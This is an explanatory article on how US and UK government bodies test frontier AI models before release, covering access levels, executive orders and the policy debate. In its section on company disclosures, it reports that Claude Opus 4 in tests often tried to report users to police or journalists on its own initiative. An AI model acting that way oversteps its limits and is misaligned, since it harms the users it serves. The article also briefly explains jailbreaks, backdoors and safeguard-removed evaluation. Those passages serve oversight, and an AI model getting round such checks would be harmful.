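# Government access to frontier AI models before release, including classified testing

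## What early government access to AI models means

Early government access means that an AI company lets a public body examine or use a model before offering it to customers. The United States and the United Kingdom run the best-known programmes. Companies take part in both by agreement. British testers have no legal power to demand a model, and the American scheme of June 2026 is formally voluntary. Some of the American testing is classified, meaning that its methods, thresholds or results are legally secret and open only to people with a security clearance.

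Suppose a company has just finished a model that may be able to break into computer networks. If the company sells it immediately, criminals may use it to find weaknesses before anyone repairs them. If the government gets the model first, someone has to decide which office sees it, in what form, for how long, and what that office may do with what it learns. That last decision is especially important because officials who discover a security flaw in a widely used program can either tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it against a foreign network.

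A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Release is the point at which the developer makes a model available to customers or the public, and in 2026 that point became hard to identify. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that its rival OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, planned to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a few organisations vetted by the federal government. The phrase "before release" therefore needs a reference point. Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), which the Federal Register published in June 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives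 the government up to 30 days of access before a developer shares a model with "other trusted partners", which can happen well before general sale.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, in hacking or biology for example, whether or not its safeguards would allow it. If a model refuses to write an attack program, it has passed a test of its safeguards, but the tester still does not know whether the model could have written one.

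### Which offices are involved

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, belongs to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is the companies' main contact in the federal government for testing.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025, is a directorate of the British science and technology department, as the AI Security Institute describes itself.
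- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence and protects US national security networks, and under EO 14409 its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those above a classified threshold of hacking ability.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates US cybersecurity policy, and the NSA director has to consult its head on those decisions.
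- The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, worked with Anthropic on an automatic filter against nuclear misuse, which Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks.

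Both civilian institutes are in an insecure position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that UK AISI relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had checked them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days. Even then, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not call the outcome permanent, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026).

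### From queries to the weights

Testers can have different levels of access to a model, and each deeper level has a downside for the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels from software testing. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access gives a full view.

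Querying the model on the company's own servers is the shallowest form of access. The tester sends requests, often thousands of them through a program, and reads the answers. This shows how the product will respond to an ordinary customer, and the company risks little because the model stays on its machines. But it is rather weak evidence about danger. The model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who draws 1,000 answers will miss it about nine times in ten. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods such as this have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off).

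Testers can avoid refusals by using a version of the model with its safeguards removed. The developer leaves out the training that teaches the model to decline and switches off the filters, so a failure to write an attack program is better evidence that the model cannot write it. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced three new agreements in May 2026. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI such models in 2025, along with prototypes of its safeguards and access to its internal monitoring models. This access creates a different kind of risk for the company, because a dishonest tester could use the model for a real attack.

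Some testers are also allowed to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting does not, so it gives a firmer upper bound on what a determined user could get the model to do. Others can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. This lets them estimate how likely a given answer is without waiting for the model to produce it, which eases the one-in-10,000 problem. But a skilled reader can also use these probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets.

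Internal documents and reasoning records help a tester interpret test results. The reasoning record is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and it can show whether a poor result came from inability or from a disguised refusal. The documents cover the training data, the finished product's tools, the company's own test results and the design of its filters. Without them, a tester may not notice that a company ran its published tests only with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. A company can also give just a yes or no about its own test results. OpenAI, for instance, once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. But full disclosure would show a competitor how the training data was put together and show an attacker the thresholds that trigger the filters.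 Test transcripts may also contain hazardous details about pathogens.

The model can also run inside a government facility, and CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments. An agency can then test whether a model could break into a particular military network without sending details of that network to a company's servers. But the company may not be able to see who is using its model or what they ask it, and it has to trust the government's security and staff. EO 14409 therefore makes access subject to protections against insider threats, leaks and the theft of intellectual property.

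The deepest level of access is to the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. A tester who holds them can observe and alter the model's internal activity as it runs, and can retrain the model towards any goal. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods exposed dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. The danger to the company is just as large, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or permission. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a compromise called "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester may run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. A company can therefore install a model in a government building without handing over its weights, although a careless installation could let testers copy them.

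Most outsiders get little of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. The government institutes have received more. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute credited OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access at various stages of a model's development.

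Even deep access is of little use without enough time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and they find only the obvious problems. Longer access delays the product, and the developer may keep changing the model, so that the released version differs from the one tested. Testing after launch would avoid this mismatch, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that it comes too late to change the safeguards before release.

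### What the access is for

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* pointed out that this could mean several things. The agency might use a model through a company's service, install one in a government environment, or receive one to test the security of classified networks. These kinds of access differ in purpose as well as technical setup. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased system.

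One purpose of early access is to test models for danger. The company can use the findings to repair its safeguards, and the government can use them to prepare for coming risks. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

Early access can also give defenders a head start. They can use the model to find vulnerabilities in other people's software, which somebody must then patch before attackers obtain a similar model. In June 2026 an American official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during an exercise with US intelligence agencies. The official cautioned that finding a vulnerability is not the same as exploiting it, according to Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. CISA obtained the preview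 version of Mythos that month, though without clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

An agency may also use the model operationally, for its ordinary work, including spying and military planning. The NSA's experiments with Mythos already go beyond defence into operational use. According to Defense One's account of reporting in *The New York Times*, the agency has tried the model on the defences of American military networks and used it to search for weaknesses in Chinese and Russian ones.

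The work can look identical in all three cases, with someone asking a model to find a way into a network. The cases differ in who receives the results and what the agency hopes they will show. A tester may have reason to recommend delay. A defender wants many people to have the model quickly, as long as they are the right people. An agency that plans to use the model has an interest in the model being powerful and in keeping it after the test ends. A company that agrees to one of these arrangements has not necessarily agreed to the others.

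### Timeline

The first American agreements were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which state in writing what the parties intend and normally have no legal force. NIST announced them in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. A joint American and British test followed within weeks, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises it. The Trump administration at first began dismantling its predecessor's rules on advanced AI, but had changed course by June 2026. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the change partly to Mythos and partly to a quarrel with Anthropic over military use. The White House then completed the voluntary framework that EO 14409 had called for but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*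 (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK founds its AI Safety Institute | Cavanaugh and Camilleri |
| 29 August 2024 | The US institute announces MOUs with OpenAI and Anthropic | NIST |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a joint US and UK test | NIST |
| September 2025 | Anthropic describes a year of testing by both institutes | Anthropic |
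| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | NIST |
| Early June 2026 | President Trump signs EO 14409 and, days later, the memorandum NSPM-11, which replaces President Biden's NSM-25 of October 2024 | Federal Register; Klare |
| Mid-June 2026 | The administration orders Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models | Finley |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI confirms that GPT-5.6 will go first to vetted organisations | Stratfor |
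| August 2026 | The White House completes its testing framework and keeps it unpublished | CBS News |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for approved partners, UK AISI not among them | ITPro |
| Late September 2026 | News breaks that the White House wants US checks before British ones | Stan |
| 12 October 2026 | The UK government says that UK AISI will keep its early access | Stan |

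### The positions in dispute

Some people want civilian technical institutes to do the testing, arguing that a body that doesn't build weapons or break into networks has less reason to bias its findings. Others would put the security agencies first because they know the real threats and networks and can keep a dangerous result secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes one compromise, which would leave the final decision with cleared agencies but bring in outside assessors, because the NSA director now both sets the standard and applies it.

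People also disagree about whether government testers should have the power to block a release. Defenders of voluntary access think companies share more when nobody can punish them for what the tests find. Advocates of preclearance, a legal rule that no model may go on sale until a government body approves it, doubt that a tester without a veto can stop anything. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the American framework is voluntary in name only. Some critics object to close ties between government and AI companies, whichever office does the testing. They fear that agencies will come to depend on a handful of companies and those companies on official favour, and that a safety test will become the first stage of a military purchase.

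## The US agreements and directives, 2024 to 2026

In the United States, six documents determine who may test an unreleased model and what happens after a bad result. The agreements of 2024 and 2026 are between a government institute and individual companies. NSM-25, EO 14409 and NSPM-11 are presidential instructions to federal officials and impose no duties on companies. The testing framework of August 2026 is unpublished, and outsiders know its contents mainly from people who attended briefings.

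### The memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced separate MOUs with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. Access after release is useful too, because companies keep changing their products and customers find uses that testers never tried.

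The institute and the companies also agreed to research together how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. So in return for access, a company got advice from government specialists, some of it before the product's public release.

NIST's announcement describes the memoranda but does not reproduce them. It does not give a minimum period of access, define a major new model, or mention any consequence for a company that launches before the testers have finished. Since a memorandum of understanding normally has no legal force, the arrangement probably depended on both sides wanting it to continue.

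NIST presented the work as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on voluntary commitments that leading developers had made to his administration. The Center for American Progress notes that President Trump campaigned on repealing that order and then did so. The agreements with the companies remained in place after the repeal, and Trump's officials renegotiated them in 2026.

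### NSM-25 and the division of testing

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, eight weeks after the MOUs. Section 3.3 divides the testing of frontier models among several parts of the government.

The Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, became industry's main contact for voluntary testing before and after release. It was to lead the unclassified safety tests, which covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. Where appropriate, it was also to examine risks to privacy, free expression and other civil rights. The Energy Department became responsible for nuclear risk, and its nuclear weapons agency can run tests with "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. The NSA's AI Security Center was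 to run classified tests of hacking ability.

Both the institute and the NSA would therefore test models for hacking ability. The institute would work without classified material, while the NSA would measure how far a misused model could speed up real offensive cyber operations. The memorandum told them to coordinate.

It set its deadlines in days from the signing, which work out as follows.

| Deadline | Task |
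|---|---|
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | The NSA develops rapid classified tests of hacking ability; the Energy Department seeks to develop rapid tests of nuclear and radiological risk |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | The institute pursues tests of at least two frontier models before their release and issues guidance for developers on testing; the Energy Department completes its first evaluation of a frontier model |
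| 210 days (22 May 2025) | The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute draw up a plan for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | The institute and the Energy Department each send the President a first report, to repeat at least once a year; the Energy Department starts a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests |

The institute had only to "pursue" its tests of two models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it would have met the instruction even if every company had refused. If a company cooperated, the institute was to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities.

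The Energy Department also had to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of the model's arrival at the nuclear weapons agency. The evaluation was to cover the model as delivered and, where appropriate, the model after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. The deadline gave the department no right to delay a launch.

NSM-25 also required any agency that tested a model for safety to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would give feedback to the developer and the President's national security adviser. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on non-binding recommendations for reducing the risk.

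Clause 3.3(d) separated testing a model for danger from testing it for use. Agencies could still examine a model before its release to decide whether to buy it. The agencies considering a model for national security work would judge whether it was suitable, and the institute had no part in that decision. This kept the civilian testers out of procurement. The separation was weaker at the NSA, which would measure the dangers of a hacking model and might also want to use one. The memorandum seems to address a similar problem with chemical and biological testing, since it asked for safeguards to prevent the evaluations from being mistaken for weapons development.

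All the dates in the table fell after Trump took office on 20 January 2025. His administration was therefore responsible for carrying out instructions it had not written, and it left them formally in place for more than 16 months.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had become the next companies to sign agreements with CAISI. This was a sharp change of course for the White House, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

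As in 2024, the basic arrangement was evaluation before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. But the stated purpose had shifted. NIST had headed its 2024 announcement with AI safety research and now wrote of "national security testing". The British institute, prominent in 2024, did not appear. The tests also had a new aim, which was to help give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI.

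NIST also said that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not list the changes, so it is unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI and Anthropic now give the government more access than in 2024, or give it on stricter conditions.

Evaluators from across the government can now take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes. Staff from other agencies may therefore test a company's model even though the company signed with CAISI, a civilian office in the Commerce Department. NSM-25 had already planned for testing by several agencies, but it had assigned each of them a field. The agreements also support work in classified settings.

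Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made CAISI the industry's main contact for testing commercial AI systems. NSM-25 had given the AI Safety Institute nearly the same role. Lutnick's instruction gave that role a second basis, which became important a month later, when Trump rescinded NSM-25.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed EO 14409 on 2 June 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) mentions earlier reports that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models. Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, gives the lead role to the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of CISA. They only have to consult the commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The three lead secretaries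 had 60 days, until 1 August according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

These officials first had to develop a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities" with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers can score different models. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model. NSM-25 had been broader in this respect.

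The officials then had to decide how high a model must score to count as "covered". The NSA director makes the final decision, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. Commerce is not on that list, although it is among the departments to be consulted on the scheme as a whole. Developers and researchers receive the government's assessments only "as appropriate".

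The order is a little unclear about what the NSA director decides. Clause (a) directs the officials to determine the threshold and then reserves "such a determination" to the director. Read literally, this gives the director the power to set the threshold. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, takes it to include labelling individual models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported his complaint that a developer can decline the programme but cannot decline the label or contest the secret test behind it.

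Section 3 does not make the label depend on the developer's consent, so Koopman seems right about the text. In practice, though, the NSA would struggle to run its benchmark on an unreleased model that the developer refused to share. Developers would find the label hardest to avoid for models already on sale, because the agency could test those as a customer. Clause (b)(i) lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.

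Under clause (b)(ii), the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". A developer could offer a shorter period, such as three days. The word "other" suggests that the government is the first trusted partner to receive access.

The order does not state which agencies may use the model during those days, or whether they must report what they find. It does not limit the access to testing, but makes it subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, which the framework was supposed to spell out. Any rule against using a model on a foreign network during the review would have to be in the framework or in an agreement with the company.

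The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and banking. The order does not list the partners or set criteria for choosing them.

Section 2 of the order contains two related provisions. One tells the Homeland Security Department to help local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain covered models where appropriate. The other provides for a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate how they search for software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Without such coordination, many organisations could use the same new model to find the same flaw and report it to a manufacturer that had no time to fix it.

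**The clause on licensing.** Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow one and Congress has passed no such statute.

The clause is also limited to section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. The Center for American Progress reports that on 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The order neither authorised nor prevented this. A company that reads "voluntary" in EO 14409 still has to consider what other laws allow the government to do if it refuses.

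Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. If an official leaked a model's details, the developer would need to rely on a contract or another law.

### What NSPM-11 changed

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is about getting good models to soldiers and intelligence officers. EO 14409, by contrast, deals with how the government should handle a dangerous model before release.

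Under section 2(a), the national security agencies must make "the most advanced frontier models" widely available to their staff "without delay". Section 4(a) gave the secretary of war and the heads of the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their purchasing procedures so they could bring in such models quickly from several vendors. The memorandum describes this as closing a gap between what the public and national security staff can use.

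That wording implies that the government gets models later than the public and wants to catch up. The memorandum doesn't give any agency a right to a model before its public release, and no clause covers testing before then. Still, an official could reasonably take "without delay" as a reason to start talking to a developer before launch day.

Several other clauses make it easier for models to move around the government once they are inside:

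- Section 4(c) tells the NSA's AI Security Center and others to form partnerships with willing companies. These may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers play the part of attackers, and help with vetting employees.
- Section 4(f) orders exchanges of data and models among the national security agencies, for tasks they have in common.
- Section 5(f) asks the NSA director, the secretary of war and the director of national intelligence for standard test methods, classified where necessary.

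These tests mainly check whether a system is secure and reliable enough for the government to use. Whether releasing a model publicly would be dangerous is a separate question, although the same experts may work on both. The memorandum's vendor clauses, which seek to stop a company from disabling a model the military depends on, concern the government's position as a customer.

Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The rescission removed the presidential instruction that made a civilian institute the centre of safety testing, along with other agencies' duty to send their results there. It also removed the yearly reports to the President and clause 3.3(d), which had separated safety testing from procurement.

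NSPM-11 does not replace these provisions, and it is not addressed to Commerce. CAISI kept its agreements with the companies and Lutnick's designation, but lost the backing of NSM-25. Reports that officials had told it to stop publishing its test findings soon prompted the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office. The Energy Department could also keep testing for nuclear risk under its general powers, but without the timetable Biden had set.

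A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due within 90 days. That annex and the classified annex to NSM-25 may contain rules on early access, so the public text may not include all of the President's instructions.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework required by EO 14409 had been ready on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). EO 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official explained that unclassified documents are not necessarily for everyone.

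White House staff went through the contents with companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, and Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that Nvidia also sent staff. Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed, and their accounts agree on the main points.

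Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account of the framework, which defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a source in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also complained that these terms are unclear. A company that has just trained its best model would struggle to tell whether the framework applies.

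The reported definition also differs from the order's. EO 14409 sets the threshold by hacking ability alone, whereas national security risks could include help with biological weapons. Other reports use the narrower definition. For example, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as assessments of offensive hacking ability. The two definitions may be compatible if officials use the classified benchmark to decide what counts as a risk, but outsiders cannot check this.

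During the review of up to 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can access it, and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials from several offices would carry out the review. The administration wants models that are as close to release as possible, so that officials examine nearly the same product that customers will get. However, if they find a problem at that stage, the company may have time to adjust a filter but not to retrain the model.

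The framework leaves out open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. EO 14409 itself contains no such exception. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*.

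A practical argument for the exclusion is that the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who have little to gain from a voluntary American scheme. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the scheme was never going to be the right tool for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Testing only American open-weight models could put them at a disadvantage.

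But that is no reason to think an American open-weight model is safer than a closed one. A company can withdraw a closed model or change its filters after launch, but it can do neither with an open model once people have downloaded the weights. A check before release therefore has more value for an open model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the distinction would become harder to defend as open models caught up with closed ones in hacking ability. Officials apparently saw the difficulty and told the companies that they were considering an extension to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

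Officials appear to be putting the scheme into practice without having announced a start. In mid-August the White House was still working on testing standards and on what NIST and CISA would do, Campus Technology reported. At the end of the month the NSA's deputy director described extensive contact with the developers but did not tell Defense One which companies were taking part. In September Defense One (2026) wrote that the NSA was helping to implement the order.

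The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some unresolved questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. No public record shows a model going through the full 30-day review.

In the meantime, the White House published another agreement. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The reported commitments do not include giving the government access to models, so the accord does not replace the August framework or show how it works.

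### The six instruments compared

| Instrument | Who gives access to whom | When | Purpose | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOUs of 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic to the US AI Safety Institute | Before and after release | Testing, joint research and feedback on safety | Normally none |
| NSM-25, 24 October 2024 | Willing developers to the institute, the NSA and the Energy Department | Before and after release | Unclassified safety tests; classified tests in specialist fields | Instructed agencies only; rescinded 5 June 2026 |
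| Agreements of 5 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Before and after release | National security testing and research | Voluntary agreements |
| EO 14409, 2 June 2026 | Developers of covered frontier models to the federal government | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Assessing hacking ability and preparing defenders | Instructs agencies only; section 3 authorises no licensing |
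| NSPM-11, 5 June 2026 | Vendors to the national security agencies | "Without delay", with no right to access before release | Use in national security work | Instructs agencies only |
| Framework of August 2026 | Developers of the most advanced closed models to several federal offices | Up to 30 days, with the model close to release | Review of national security risks | Voluntary; unpublished |

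### One model on two routes

A hypothetical company has an agreement with the government's institute and has just trained a model that is good at writing attack programs. It plans to put the model on general sale on 1 October.

Under the 2024 arrangements, a company would contact the AI Safety Institute to arrange testing, assuming the agencies had built everything NSM-25 asked for. The two would agree on when testing began and which version of the model the institute received. The institute would run unclassified tests of hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomy. If the company agreed, the NSA would run classified hacking tests and the Energy Department would assess nuclear risk, and both would send their results to the institute within 30 days.

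Suppose the testers found that the model could break into a common type of industrial control system. The institute would tell the company and the national security adviser, and recommend a stronger filter. The company could install it, delay the launch or do nothing. It could start selling the model on 1 October regardless of the institute's view. If the Defense Department wanted to buy the model, it would carry out its own evaluation.

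Under the 2026 arrangements, the company could still take the model to CAISI, which might test it with the safeguards removed and bring in evaluators from other agencies. The company would also ask the government whether the model was covered because of its hacking ability. The NSA would then test the model on its classified benchmark, and the company might learn whether the model was covered without learning the threshold or seeing the test questions.

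If the model was covered, the company would have to count back from general release on 1 October. Suppose it wanted to give trusted partners access two weeks earlier, on 17 September. Under EO 14409, the government's 30 days come before the partners' access, so the government's period could start as early as 18 August. Fortune describes the 30 days only as coming before release. If that means general release, the government's period would start on 1 September and overlap with the partners'. An outsider cannot tell which reading is right without the framework's text.

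The company and the government would choose the partners together, perhaps a bank, an electricity supplier and a maker of security software. The partners would look for weaknesses in their own systems, and the clearinghouse would help coordinate the repairs. Formally, the company could then launch on 1 October without asking permission, and it could also have declined to take part at the beginning.

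The one well-documented case was less orderly and came before the framework was finished. On 26 June, OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 instead of the open launch it had planned. On 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration gave what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. EO 14409 has no step at which the government approves general sale, but our imagined company would probably wait for approval anyway, particularly after seeing the export controls on Anthropic. If the company published the model's weights instead of selling access, the August framework would not apply to it.

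## The case for testing by civilian institutes

NSM-25 put a civilian institute at the centre of American testing, but EO 14409 moved the lead elsewhere. People who would rather see bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI in charge argue that governments have to test advanced models themselves, because companies cannot do the whole job. They also argue that the testers should be technical specialists with no power to punish, because companies will show them more.

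### What companies cannot do alone

Companies test their own models before release and employ many of the best testers, but they also face competitive pressure. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the five leading American developers had only voluntary safety frameworks, and that these were getting more expensive to follow. Promising to guard against a theoretical danger is easy, but once a model can do the dangerous thing, keeping the promise may require an expensive safeguard or a delayed launch.

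At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google agreed to report publicly on what its AI systems could do and who outside the company had helped assess them. The next year, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published a brief summary of the model three weeks after the launch, and the fuller safety evaluation more than a month after the launch.

A company can also suffer for disclosing what its tests find. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, when testers encouraged it to take the initiative, often tried to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists. The disclosure drew criticism, although later tests found that several rivals' models sometimes did the same. A body that ran the same test on every company's model and published the results would remove much of this disadvantage. When the British government founded its institute, it complained in *Introducing the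 AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) that developers' own research had "no common standard in quality or consistency" and that outsiders could not verify the results.

The department also argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, if a model gives a detailed answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know whether the answer is correct to judge whether it is dangerous. The correct answer is secret, so a company without access to such secrets cannot write the test questions or judge the model's answers.

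This is a good argument for government testing but a weaker one for having a civilian institute do it. In the United States, the Energy Department holds the nuclear secrets and the NSA has much of the hacking expertise. Egan and colleagues answer that each of these agencies still needs people who understand AI models, and that one office should build up that skill and lend it to the others. They want CAISI to complement the specialists, not replace them.

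Governments also need time to prepare for new AI capabilities. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million top programmers. Mitre is a vice president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. If officials learned of such a model from the announcement, they could do little at first. Egan and colleagues point out that many useful responses lie outside AI. Operators of power and water systems have to strengthen their networks, and health agencies have to build up defences against new pathogens. A new federal regulation can take two to three years.

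The UK AI Security Institute was founded to "minimise surprise", and testing frontier models also gives warning about other models. In July 2026 it found that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An official who learns in March what the best closed model can do should therefore expect people to be able to download a similarly capable model between July and October.

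That finding supports testing in general more strongly than it supports testing before release. An institute could open an ordinary customer account on launch day and still have most of those months to prepare. Early access adds a few weeks, which matter mainly for the new model itself. Criminals may start using it on launch day, and until then the company can still repair the safeguards before anyone can get round them.

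### Why the testers have no veto

The British government wrote in 2023 that its AI Safety Institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes its work as a "secondary check" and a "supplementary layer of oversight". This limited role is a large part of the case for testing by civilian institutes.

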